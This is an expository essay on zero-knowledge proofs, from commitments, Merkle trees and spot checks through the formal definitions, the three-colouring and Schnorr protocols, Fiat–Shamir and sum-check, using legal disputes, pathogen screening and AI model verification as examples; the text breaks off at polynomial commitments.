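# Zero-knowledge proofs as a way to verify claims between parties that do not trust each other

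## The problem of proving a claim about something secret

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) first described the idea. It remained mostly theoretical for about three decades because proving complicated statements took too much computation. Blockchains then gave it a practical use. Some of them let users hide the details of a payment while the public network still checks that the payment is valid. Researchers have since proposed zero-knowledge proofs for other settings where parties distrust each other and have information to keep secret, including inspecting nuclear warheads and overseeing algorithms.

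### Disclosure or trust

A party that makes a claim about something secret can usually either show the evidence, which reveals the secret, or keep the secret and ask others to trust the claim.

For example, a laboratory has sequenced a set of viruses but has not yet published the sequences. A regulator wants to know whether any of them matches a list of controlled pathogens. If the laboratory hands the sequences over, a rival may obtain them and publish first, and if one of them is dangerous, another office will have a copy of it. If the laboratory refuses, the regulator can only trust what the laboratory says about them.

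Companies that build AI models face the same choice. A current AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The developer sets the weights through training, in which a program goes through a large body of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Running the finished model on an input is called inference. Developers usually keep the weights secret because a leading model is expensive to train and its weights can be copied for almost nothing. Suppose a developer claims that the model now answering its customers is the one that passed a safety test in the spring. An outsider who cannot see the weights has no direct way to check whether the two models are the same.

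Courts have long dealt with this problem. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti et al., 2022), written by a group of lawyers and cryptographers that includes Goldwasser, calls it a "verification dilemma" and finds some of the most acute cases in trade secret suits. A plaintiff who accuses a competitor of stealing a trade secret must describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant to contest it. But the law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a plaintiff who reveals too much in a public filing can lose both the case and the secret.

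Having to disclose secrets in court can also hurt defendants. In a 1980s dispute over the price of syrup, a judge ordered Coca-Cola to reveal secret ingredients to a bottling company under a protective order. Coca-Cola is said to have settled instead, though Bamberger and colleagues could not confirm this. If the story is true, the company may have given up a case it would have won.

The law offers only limited remedies. A nondisclosure agreement lets the injured party claim damages after a leak, but only if it can prove the leak. Protective orders restrict what the other side may do with a secret, but litigants have broken them. Parties can also bring in a neutral expert. When Calendar Research accused the ticket company StubHub of taking its source code, both sides gave confidential information to such an expert in settlement talks. After the talks failed, StubHub tried to hire the same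 person as its own witness, but the court disqualified the expert. These remedies all depend on controlling people who have already learned the secret, whereas zero-knowledge proofs are meant to let people check the claim without learning it.

### The parts of a proof

The prover makes a claim, called the statement, and the verifier checks it. Both parties know the statement, but only the prover knows the witness, which is the secret information that makes the statement true.

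Bamberger and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that 77 is the product of two prime numbers. The witness is the pair 7 and 11. A short public program can take two numbers, test whether each is prime, and check whether their product is 77. The prover has to convince the verifier that it holds an input this program would accept, without revealing the input. Anyone can factor 77, so its factors are not secret in practice. But nobody knows a practical way to factor a suitably chosen number of several hundred digits, so a prover that knows the factors of such a number has a real secret to protect.

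Any claim that a program could check, given the secret, can serve as a statement, so statements are not limited to arithmetic. The laboratory's program would compare sequences with the regulator's list, and the developer's would compare two sets of weights. A claim that nobody can turn into a program does not qualify, and Bamberger and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to prove its secret algorithm is "novel". No program tests for novelty as such, but the firm and its investor could agree on a list of earlier algorithms and a numerical measure of similarity. The firm could then prove that its algorithm scores below some threshold against each of them. This claim is narrower than the one the investor started with, and the two sides have to agree on its terms before the proof begins.

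A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement fails to convince the verifier, except with a small probability that the parties can fix in advance. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

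Zero-knowledge proofs suit parties that distrust each other because soundness must hold even if the prover cheats, and zero knowledge must hold even if the verifier does. In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark that the verifier need not trust the prover's machine or even know what program it runs. The verifier only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

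Ordinary proofs lack the third property. The 1985 paper gives the example of a network of points and lines, where the question is whether some round trip along the lines visits every point exactly once. The obvious proof is to draw the trip, but that gives the verifier the route as well as the answer, and the route may have been very hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how much of this extra information a proof has to contain, and showed that for a certain problem in number theory it can contain essentially none.

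Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story by the mathematician Ron Aharoni that illustrates how someone can be convinced of a claim without learning the secret behind it. A man boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend pulls off a handful where he cannot see it and asks how many needles she is holding. If he can do what he claims, he subtracts the new count from the old one and gives the right number. Otherwise he has to guess, and he will almost certainly be wrong. The friend hears only the number of needles in her own hand, which she could have counted herself. Because she chose the handful at random, a correct answer convinces her without revealing how many needles are on the tree.

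### Hashes and commitments

The story works because the man cannot change the tree. A digital secret is easier to change, and a prover who could change it halfway through would adapt it to each question. Most of the proposals for using these proofs therefore begin by fixing the secret, usually with a hash function.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, called the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs in a single letter gives a completely different one. Hash functions are useful here because nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Neither property has been proven, but cryptographers believe in both because many people have tried to break the standard functions and failed.

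The prover can use a hash function to make a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. Bamberger and colleagues compare this to writing the secret on paper, locking it in a box, and handing over the box while keeping the key. A commitment must be hiding, so that the verifier cannot learn the secret, and binding, so that the prover cannot change it later. To make one, the prover can attach a long random string to the secret, hash the two together and publish the result. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the secret and the random string, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. The random string stops the verifier from finding the secret by testing guesses. If the secret were just "yes" or "no" and the prover hashed that word alone, the verifier could hash both words and see which one matched.

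Commitments already partly solve the problem in court. Suppose a company says that a competitor stole its customer list. The company publishes a commitment to its list, and the competitor discloses its own list. The company then proves in zero knowledge that the two lists share, say, 412 names, with its hidden list as the witness. The roles can be reversed to keep the competitor's list hidden, and a related technique called secure multiparty computation lets both sides keep their lists hidden. The court still has to decide whether 412 shared names amount to theft.

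A New York case shows what a commitment could do for software. From 2011 the city's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse DNA mixtures from crime scenes. Courts accepted the results partly because a state commission had approved the program. The examiner's office refused to show the code to the defence until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. An expert for the defence then found a function that sometimes discarded data without telling the user, and argued that someone must have added it after the approval. If the office had committed to the approved code at the start, it could have issued each result with a proof that it came from that code, and a changed program would have failed the check.

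Bamberger and colleagues think the office should not have had this option, because it had no good reason for secrecy and should have published the code. They also worry that easily produced proofs could encourage too much secrecy, since a verifier who can get a narrow answer may stop asking for the documents. This seems a serious objection, because a proof covers only the statement the parties chose, while an expert who reads the code can find a fault that nobody thought to ask about.

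Another limit of commitments comes up in nearly every application. A commitment fixes whatever data the prover chose, which may be the wrong data. The company in the example could commit to an invented customer list that happens to overlap with its competitor's. A proof about that list would be mathematically flawless but worthless to the court. Bamberger and colleagues state explicitly that a zero-knowledge proof cannot address this failure. Something else, such as an outside auditor, a contract, or a court order with penalties for contempt, has to tie the committed data to the real object.

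### Committing to a long list

The secret is often a long list of records, and the verifier needs to see only one of them. The verifier could check a single hash of the whole list only by getting the whole list. The usual solution is a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described in the patent *Method of providing digital signatures*.

With eight records, the prover first hashes each one to get *h*1 to *h*8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get *h*12, *h*34, *h*56 and *h*78. Doing the same with these four gives *h*1234 and *h*5678, and hashing those two together gives the Merkle root. The prover publishes only the root.

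Now the verifier asks for record 5. The prover sends the record along with three sibling hashes, *h*6, *h*78 and *h*1234, and the verifier rebuilds the path to the top:

1. It hashes record 5 to get *h*5.
2. It hashes *h*5 with *h*6 to get *h*56.
3. It hashes *h*56 with *h*78 to get *h*5678.
4. It hashes *h*1234 with *h*5678 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two match, record 5 was in that place on the list when the prover published the root. To substitute a different record, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The other seven records stay secret if the prover attached a random string to each before hashing. Without these strings, the verifier could guess the contents of record 6 and check each guess against *h*6.

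The path grows more slowly than the list, because each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the path. For a list of about a million records, the path contains 20 sibling hashes, which at 256 bits each come to 640 bytes.

### Spot checks

A Merkle root also makes sampling possible. The prover commits to all its records, the verifier picks a few at random, and the prover opens those. The commitment must come first, because a prover who knew the selection beforehand could make sure that those few records would pass inspection.

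If a prover has falsified a fraction *p* of the records, a single random check finds no false record with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. A verifier who makes 300 checks therefore has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing every false record if 1% of the records are false, and about a 74% chance (0.999^300) if 0.1% are false.

| Share of records that are false | All 300 checks miss | All 3,000 checks miss |
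|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

The number of random records needed to check a long list hardly depends on the list's length. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues use this in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to check whether a storage company still holds a customer's file. If the company has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, a request for 460 random blocks detects it with over 99% probability, and about the same number would be enough for a file a thousand times as large.

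Spot checks reveal every opened record to the verifier, so 300 checks reveal 300 records, unless the prover uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that each chosen record meets the agreed rule. The verifier must also be able to recognise a false record, for instance by comparing it with a physical sample or repeating the computation it describes.

Small falsehoods are harder to catch. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that sampling will not find a change of one byte, so they store the file with enough redundancy that its owner can repair small losses. An attacker then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, and sampling catches that. This works for storage because the owner only wants the file back. Redundancy does not help an inspector looking for a single falsified entry in a laboratory's log of a million, and 300 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. To be reasonably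 sure of catching it, the inspector needs a check that covers every entry.

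## What "zero knowledge" means exactly

A zero-knowledge proof can verify a claim about every entry in the laboratory's log without showing the inspector any of them. The inspector needs to know what an accepted proof rules out, and the laboratory needs to know what the inspector could learn from it. Cryptographers define both exactly, and their definition of zero knowledge is narrower than "reveals nothing" suggests.

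### Interactive proofs

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can read and check. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks a prover questions that depend on random coin tosses, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length.

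Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* gives an example of a kind of claim that a conversation can prove but no known short text can. Take two networks of points and lines, with the points numbered. The prover claims that no renumbering turns one network into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover, who must say which network it came from. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If it is false, the two are the same network under different numberings, so the renumbered copy gives no information about the coin toss and the prover is right only half the time. A prover making a false claim passes 40 rounds with probability 2^−40, or about one in a trillion.

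A verifier who follows the rules learns nothing from the answers, because it already knew them. But a dishonest verifier could send a third network from somewhere else and might learn from the answer which of the two networks it matches. Goldwasser and colleagues point out the same weakness in a similar protocol from number theory. Goldreich and colleagues fix it in their protocol by making the verifier first show that it knows the answer to its own question. Because of such attacks, the definition of zero knowledge has to cover every possible verifier, including those that break the rules.

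### The definitions in symbols

Let *x* be the statement and *L* the set of true statements of its kind, such as all pairs of networks that really differ. *P* and *V* are the honest prover and verifier, while *P*′ and *V*′ are any prover and verifier, who may cheat. Completeness and soundness then read:

- If *x* is in *L*, then Pr[*V* accepts *x* after talking to *P*] ≥ 1 − *δ*.
- If *x* is not in *L*, then for every *P*′, Pr[*V* accepts *x* after talking to *P*′] ≤ *ε*.

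In many protocols *δ* is zero. The soundness error is *ε*, and *k* rounds with fresh coin tosses reduce it to *ε*^*k*. Goldreich and colleagues report that a zero-knowledge proof can have zero soundness error only for statements that the verifier could have checked efficiently by itself.

The third definition concerns the verifier's view, which consists of the messages it receives, its own coin tosses, and whatever it knew beforehand, written *z*. A simulator *S* is an efficient procedure that gets *x* and *z* but has neither the witness nor any contact with the prover. A protocol is zero-knowledge under the following condition:

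- For every efficient *V*′ there is a simulator *S* such that, for every *x* in *L* and every *z*, the output *S*(*x*, *z*) is indistinguishable from the view of *V*′ after talking to *P*.

The existence of a simulator shows that nothing leaks. Suppose the verifier had a method for extracting something useful from the conversation, such as one digit of the witness. It could run the simulator on its own and apply the method to the simulated conversation. The method must work there too, because otherwise it would distinguish real conversations from simulated ones, which contradicts the definition. The verifier could therefore have learned the digit without the prover. The friend in the story about the pine needles could have simulated her conversation by writing it down before asking her question.

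The view has to include the verifier's coin tosses, as an example from Goldwasser and colleagues shows. A prover knows the factors of a number, here 77. The verifier secretly picks a number, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by 77. The prover replies with a random square root of that remainder. An outsider who reads the two messages learns nothing, since anyone could produce such a pair by picking the root first. But the verifier also knows the number it picked. Suppose it picked 10. It sends 23, the remainder of 100, and the square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the prover replies with 45, the verifier subtracts 10 to get 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. The reply 32 also reveals the factors, so the verifier learns them half the time.

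The prior knowledge *z* matters because a verifier may use what it learned from an earlier conversation. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a zero-knowledge protocol is still zero-knowledge when repeated many times, but they could not prove this without *z* in the definition.

### Proving that a map can be three-coloured

A map can be drawn as a network, with a point for each country and a line between each pair of neighbours. The network is three-colourable if each point can have one of three colours without any line joining two points of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one for every large network that has one, or to tell whether one exists.

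Suppose the prover knows a colouring and wants to prove that one exists without showing it. Goldreich and colleagues first describe their protocol with locked boxes. Each round has five steps:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for instance by swapping red and blue throughout, and recolours the network.
2. It locks each point's colour in a separate box marked with the point's number, and gives the verifier all the boxes.
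3. The verifier picks a line at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
5. The verifier opens them and rejects unless it finds two different colours out of the three.

In the digital version commitments replace the boxes.

An honest prover always passes. If no valid colouring exists, whatever the prover locked away fails on at least one line. In a network with *E* lines, the verifier picks a failing line with probability at least 1/*E*, so a cheating prover passes one round with probability at most 1 − 1/*E*, and *k* rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/*E*)^*k*. With 100 lines, it takes 2,759 rounds to bring that bound down to 2^−40. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe *E*² rounds, which here means 10,000 rounds and a bound of about *e*^−100.

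The calculation is the same as for spot checks of a log, but repetition reveals less. Each extra spot check opened another record, whereas here the prover shuffles the colours and makes new commitments for every round. The verifier only ever sees two different colours in random order, which it could have produced itself by rolling a die. If the prover skipped the shuffle, the verifier would gradually learn the whole colouring.

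This intuition is not yet a proof, because a dishonest verifier might study the closed boxes before choosing its line. The simulator therefore runs the verifier's program itself and can return it to an earlier state, much as a player reloads a saved game. For each round, the simulator picks a line, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, and fills every other box with a meaningless value. If the program chooses that line, the simulator opens the two boxes and keeps the round. Otherwise, it discards the attempt, restores the program to its state before the round, and tries again.

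As long as the closed boxes hide their contents, the program cannot tell which line the simulator prepared, so it asks for that line about once in *E* attempts. For 100 lines and 2,759 rounds, the simulator needs about 276,000 attempts. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting record from a real one, even though the simulator has no colouring. A cheating prover cannot use the same method, because a live verifier will not let it redo a round it has lost.

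### From maps to every checkable claim

The map-colouring protocol matters because any claim whose witness an efficient program can check can be restated as a claim about three-colouring. Computer scientists call this class of claims NP.

The translation first turns the checking program into a list of simple logical conditions on bits, then turns that list into a network that has a valid colouring exactly when some witness satisfies every condition. Three points joined to each other must all have different colours, so their colours can stand for "true", "false" and "neutral". Any other point joined to the neutral one must then be true or false, so it can represent a bit. Small groups of extra points enforce each condition. Both parties can build the network from the public statement, and the prover can turn its witness into a colouring. Goldreich and colleagues show that a prover with the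 witness needs no unusual computing power for the rest of the proof.

Their theorem depends on the unproven assumption that secure commitments exist. Later work under the same assumption extended the result to every statement that has an interactive proof.

The method is far too slow for practical use. A network with ten million lines would need about 277 million rounds, and the prover would have to send a new commitment for each point in every round. The theorem establishes which claims can have a zero-knowledge proof, but other techniques made such proofs fast enough to use.

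### Schnorr's protocol

Some statements have enough mathematical structure to be proved in a much shorter conversation. The German mathematician Claus Schnorr designed one so that smart cards, which had little computing power, could prove their identity to a terminal. *On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010) presents it in the form used here.

All calculations with powers use remainders modulo a prime *p*. In this example *p* is 23 and the base *g* is 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after eleven steps, since 2^11 = 2,048 leaves remainder 1, so mathematicians say that 2 has order *q* = 11 and they calculate with exponents modulo 11. The prover's secret is *w* = 7. Its public key is *h* = *g*^*w* = 2^7 = 128, which leaves remainder 13. The prover wants to show that it knows the exponent behind 13:

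1. It picks a random number *r* = 4 and sends the first message *a* = *g*^*r* = 16.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *e* = 3.
3. The prover sends the answer *z* = *r* + *ew* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that *g*^*z* = *a* × *h*^*e*. The left side is 2^3 = 8, and the right side is 16 × 13^3, which is also 8 modulo 23.

The secret number *r* masks *w* in the answer. In this example, anyone can find the exponent 7 by trying all eleven possibilities. To prevent this, Schnorr (1991), in *Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards*, uses a *p* of at least 512 bits and a *q* of at least 140 bits, and warns that *p* may soon have to grow as attacks improve.

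To see why the protocol is sound, suppose the prover could answer a second challenge after sending the same first message. For *e* = 5 the answer is 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, or 6 modulo 11. Subtracting one answer from the other removes *r*:

*w* = (6 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 3/2 modulo 11

Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves remainder 1. This gives 18, which is 7 modulo 11, so the secret is 7. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can therefore calculate the secret. A prover who does not know it can prepare for only one challenge and must hope that the verifier picks that one. In a single exchange, the chance of success is 1/8 with eight possible challenges and 2^−72 with the 72-bit challenges that Schnorr proposes for signatures.

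A simulator produces the same kind of transcript by working backwards. It picks a challenge and an answer at random, here 2 and 9, and then calculates the first message that fits them, *a* = *g*^9 × *h*^−2. Here *g*^9 is 6, *h*^2 is 8, and dividing by 8 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 3, so *a* is 18. The transcript (18, 2, 9) passes the verifier's check, although the simulator never used the secret.

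| Transcript | First message | Challenge | Answer | Both sides of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Real, same first message | 16 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Simulated | 18 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

This simulator works for an honest verifier, whose challenge does not depend on the first message. If a dishonest verifier calculates its challenge from the first message, the simulator has to guess that challenge in advance. It would guess correctly about half the time with two possible challenges, but almost never with 2^72. Damgård therefore says that nobody knows whether the protocol is fully zero-knowledge, or whether some verifier could learn *w* over many conversations. He calls it honest-verifier zero-knowledge and treats it as a building block for protocols that withstand cheating verifiers.

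### Truth and knowledge

Anyone can check the statement "13 is a power of 2 modulo 23" without a prover, because 13 raised to the 11th power leaves remainder 1 and only the powers of 2 have that property. A proof that the statement is true would therefore be useless. The terminal needs to verify that the card holds the exponent to which 2 is raised to get 13, and soundness as defined above does not cover that.

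Cryptographers define knowledge through an extractor, a procedure that may run the prover's program, rewind it and run it again. A protocol is a proof of knowledge if an extractor can get the witness out of every prover that convinces the verifier often enough. In the definition Damgård uses, "often enough" means with a probability *ε* greater than the knowledge error *κ*. The extractor must then find a witness in expected time of at most |*x*|^*c* / (*ε* − *κ*), where |*x*| is the length of the statement and *c* is a constant, so it has to work faster when the prover is more likely to convince the verifier. For Schnorr's protocol with *t*-bit challenges, *κ* is 2^−*t*, and the extractor uses the subtraction shown above.

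A protocol can have both an extractor and a zero-knowledge guarantee because a real verifier cannot rewind the prover, so it gets only one answer for each first message. The secret is therefore safe only if the prover never uses the same *r* twice. A card with a faulty random number generator could send 16 on two different days, answer two different challenges, and so reveal its secret to anyone who recorded both conversations.

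The distinction also matters for claims about committed data. A hash is so short that a vast number of possible files share each one. Suppose the laboratory publishes a hash and proves only that a harmless file of sequences with this hash exists. That is almost certainly true whatever the laboratory has in its freezer, even if nobody could find such a file. The regulator needs a proof that the laboratory knows one. Since nobody can find two files with the same hash, the file the laboratory knows must be the one it committed to.

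Even a proof of knowledge does not show that only the prover knows the secret, or that the prover stores it. The prover could forward each challenge to a partner who has the secret and pass the answers back.

### Grades of certainty and secrecy

Soundness as defined above holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems guarantee only that cheating would take an infeasible amount of computation. Cryptographers call these systems "arguments", though most people call both kinds "proofs". The practical systems in later sections are mostly arguments.

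Zero knowledge has three grades, which differ in what "indistinguishable" means. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives either a real view or a simulated one and must say which it is. In perfect zero knowledge, the two have exactly the same probabilities, so no judge can do better than guess. In statistical zero knowledge, they differ so slightly that even a judge with unlimited time can do almost no better than guess from a reasonable number of samples. In computational zero knowledge, the two may differ greatly, but no efficient judge can find the difference. The simulated three-colouring record is only computationally indistinguishable from a real one, because most of its closed boxes contain a meaningless value, which a judge who could break the commitments would see immediately.

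Ideally, a proof would combine perfect secrecy with soundness against unlimited provers. Goldreich and colleagues explain that three-colouring and the other hardest problems in NP cannot have such a proof unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. Either the prover or the verifier therefore has to rely on a computational assumption.

Which party should accept that risk depends largely on how long the secret must be kept. A prover can only exploit a broken commitment scheme during the conversation. If someone breaks the scheme ten years later, proofs already accepted are still good, but a verifier who kept a recording could then open the old commitments and read the secret. For data that must stay secret for decades, such as a dangerous genome, this favours an argument with perfect or statistical zero knowledge.

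In lecture notes for a university cryptography course, Block (2026) counts roughly 24 notions of zero knowledge, which combine the three grades with the kind of verifier, the treatment of prior knowledge and the strength of soundness. He writes that people who say "zero-knowledge proof" usually mean at least computational zero knowledge and soundness, with secrecy against an honest verifier. A party that wants to reveal nothing to an adversary should therefore ask which notion a product meets.

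### What a perfect proof can still disclose

Zero knowledge limits what the verifier learns beyond the truth of the statement, but not how much the statement itself reveals. If the laboratory proves to a regulator that one of its unpublished sequences is smallpox, the proof may hide everything else about the collection, but the regulator still learns the most sensitive fact about it. A statement can also contain clues to the witness. Anyone can find the secret exponent for the public key 13 by trying eleven numbers, however carefully the prover runs the protocol.

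Individually harmless answers can also reveal a lot together. Repeating a proof of one statement reveals nothing new, but every new statement can reveal one more bit. A verifier that can choose the statements freely can find any number below a million with 20 questions such as "is it more than 500,000?". It could also learn a viral genome of 30,000 letters, each one of four possible bases, by asking of each letter whether it is A or C and then whether it is A or G. This would take 60,000 perfect zero-knowledge proofs.

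The parties can guard against this by agreeing beforehand on a short list of statements and by combining questions where possible. A single proof that no sequence in the collection matches any entry on the regulator's list gives the regulator one bit, while separate answers for each sequence and each entry would give it thousands.

Refusing to give a proof can also reveal information. The definition of zero knowledge covers only true statements, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that a prover need not convince anyone that a false statement is false. Suppose a regulator asks every laboratory to prove that it holds no listed pathogen. Laboratories that hold one cannot comply. If 10% of laboratories hold one, and 5% of the others refuse for unrelated reasons such as cost, then a laboratory's refusal raises the probability that it holds a listed pathogen from 10% to about 69% (0.10 out of 0.145),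 even though it sent no proof.

A laboratory's refusal to give a proof reveals nothing only if it would have refused whatever the answer was, for example under a published policy of proving nothing about unpublished work. Such a policy is hard to maintain if the other side can penalize refusals. If an agreement requires proofs, a party with a secret should expect it to be exposed, or at least expect to come under suspicion.

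A prover's behavior during the conversation may also reveal information. Goldreich and colleagues assume that the verifier cannot tell from a delay how many steps the prover took. They add that in real applications it sometimes can, and that the definition would then need adjusting. For example, if a program takes longer when a sequence nearly matches the list, the timing may reveal information that the messages do not.

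### Passing the conviction on

A verifier generally cannot use the transcript of an interactive proof to convince someone else. Anyone could have produced (18, 2, 9) without the secret, so the transcript is no evidence that the prover ever took part. The verifier was convinced because it chose the challenge itself after the first message had arrived, but a third party has only the verifier's word that this happened.

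The exchange also convinces a third party if the verifier forwards the prover's first message in each round to that party, which only then picks a random challenge. Nobody could have made up the first message by working backwards from a challenge that did not yet exist. If the third party instead handed over a list of challenges in advance, the verifier could use it to make up the whole transcript alone.

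Schnorr points out that a dishonest verifier can also make the transcript convincing without any help. It calculates the challenge by hashing the prover's first message together with a text of its own choice. A forger can no longer work backwards from a chosen challenge, because it would have to find a first message that, hashed with the text, gives that challenge. The prover's answer therefore completes a valid digital signature on a text the prover has never seen. Schnorr's remedy is for the prover to send only a hash of its first message, so that the verifier does not know the message when it picks the challenge.

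A prover that wants to convince only the verifier can use a construction that Damgård describes, in which it shows that it knows at least one of two secrets without showing which. It runs the protocol honestly for the secret it knows and simulates the conversation for the other. The two challenges must combine to the one the verifier sent, so the prover can choose only one of them freely. If the second secret is the verifier's own key, the verifier is convinced because it knows it did not make the proof itself. Nobody else has reason to be convinced, since the verifier could have made it.

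Other provers want their proofs to convince people who took no part in the exchange. A company with a thousand customers to convince would rather publish one proof than run the protocol a thousand times. It can openly use the dishonest verifier's trick and calculate the challenge by hashing its own first message, so that anyone can check the proof.

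## Turning a dialogue into a short certificate for any computation

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed this use of a hash function in 1986, and nearly all of today's short proofs depend on it.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover hashes the statement and its first message to get the first challenge. If the protocol has more rounds, the prover adds each new message to a transcript and hashes the whole transcript to get the next challenge. It then publishes its messages as a single file, and any reader can recover the challenges by repeating the hashing.

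This works only if the verifier's messages are nothing but random numbers. Three-colouring and Schnorr's protocol meet that condition, but the test for two different networks does not, because the verifier has to keep its coin toss secret.

Soundness now depends on the hash function. The prover must not be able to steer the challenge, or learn it before fixing the message it is meant to test. Security proofs usually treat the hash function as a "random oracle", an imaginary function that returns a fresh random output for every new input. A real hash function is a short public program, so it cannot be a random oracle.

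A prover working alone can also retry in private. In a live conversation, a cheating prover with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would almost certainly be caught by the verifier. With a hash, it can discard each failed attempt, change its first message and hash again, and a modern graphics card can calculate a trillion hashes within minutes. Designers therefore usually aim for a soundness error of around 2^−128, so that cheating would take far more attempts than any computer can make.

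### Writing a program as equations

To prove a claim about an arbitrary program, the parties first rewrite the program as equations over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 100 form a finite field under arithmetic modulo 101. Real systems use much larger fields.

An arithmetic circuit breaks the program down into additions and multiplications, with equations that link their inputs and outputs. Suppose the prover claims to know two numbers below 16 whose product is 77. The equation *a* × *b* = 77 is not enough. Modulo 101, 2 × 89 = 178 also leaves 77, and in fact every nonzero *a* has some partner *b* that works. The circuit therefore has to force both numbers to be small, which it can do by splitting them into bits:

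- *a* = *a*0 + 2*a*1 + 4*a*2 + 8*a*3
- *a*0² = *a*0, and the same for the other three bits

Only 0 and 1 equal their own square, so *a* must lie between 0 and 15. With the same equations for *b*, the only solutions left are 7 and 11, in either order.

Other parts of a program translate in similar ways. The instruction "if *s* is 1, take *u*, otherwise take *v*" becomes *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *v*, with *s*² = *s*. A loop becomes one copy of its equations for each pass. The circuit calculates both branches of every condition and needs a fixed maximum number of passes, which is one reason producing a proof takes more computation than running the original program.

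The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value in a long table called the trace. A verifier who checked every equation against this table would do as much work as the program did, and would see the secrets. A verifier who checked only a few random rows would probably miss a single false one, like the falsified entry in the laboratory's log.

Polynomials make a single false entry easy to detect. Exactly one polynomial of degree below *n* passes through any *n* values, just as exactly one straight line passes through two points. If two tables with a million entries differ in one place, they have different polynomials, which agree at no more than 999,999 points. In a field with 2^128 elements, comparing the polynomials at one random point misses the difference with a probability of about 2^−108.

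### The sum-check protocol

The equations still have to become a claim about one polynomial. The error of an equation is its left side minus its right side, and all the errors must be zero. The verifier picks random weights and asks for the weighted sum of the errors. This sum is zero if every error is zero, and almost never zero otherwise. That leaves one sum to check, which may have a billion terms.

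The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published around 1990, lets the verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms. For example, suppose the prover claims that, modulo 101, the values of the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* + 3 add up to 16 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The claim is true, since the four values are 3, 3, 4 and 6.

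1. The prover leaves *x* open and adds up over *y*, which gives *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 4*X* + 6. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 10, add up to 16.
2. The verifier picks the random challenge 5. Since 4 × 5 + 6 = 26, the prover must now show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*) = 10*Y* + 8. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 18, add up to 26.
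4. The verifier picks the random challenge 7 and gets 10 × 7 + 8 = 78. It then calculates *g*(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 3 = 78 for itself, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 17 instead. The true polynomial 4*X* + 6 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 5*X* + 6, whose values 6 and 11 add up to 17. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at 0. At the challenge 5, the false line gives 31 where the true value is 26, so the prover must now justify another false claim. It can succeed only if a challenge falls where the false line meets the true one, which has a chance of at most 1/101 in each round. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

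For *v* variables, each with degree at most *d*, the soundness error is at most *vd*/|*F*|, where |*F*| is the number of elements in the field. A sum with 2^30 terms (about a billion) has 30 variables. With degree 3 and a field of 2^128 elements, the error is at most 90/2^128, which is below 2^−121. The verifier reads 30 short polynomials and evaluates *g* once.

Sum-check on its own is not zero-knowledge, because a polynomial such as 4*X* + 6 reveals partial sums of the prover's data. Systems that must keep the data secret mask these polynomials with random numbers or send commitments in their place.

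### Committing to a polynomial

In the example, the verifier could calculate *g*(5, 7) because it knew *g*. In a real proof, *g* contains the secret trace, so the prover uses a polynomial commitment, which fixes a polynomial and later lets the prover show its value at one point without revealing the rest.

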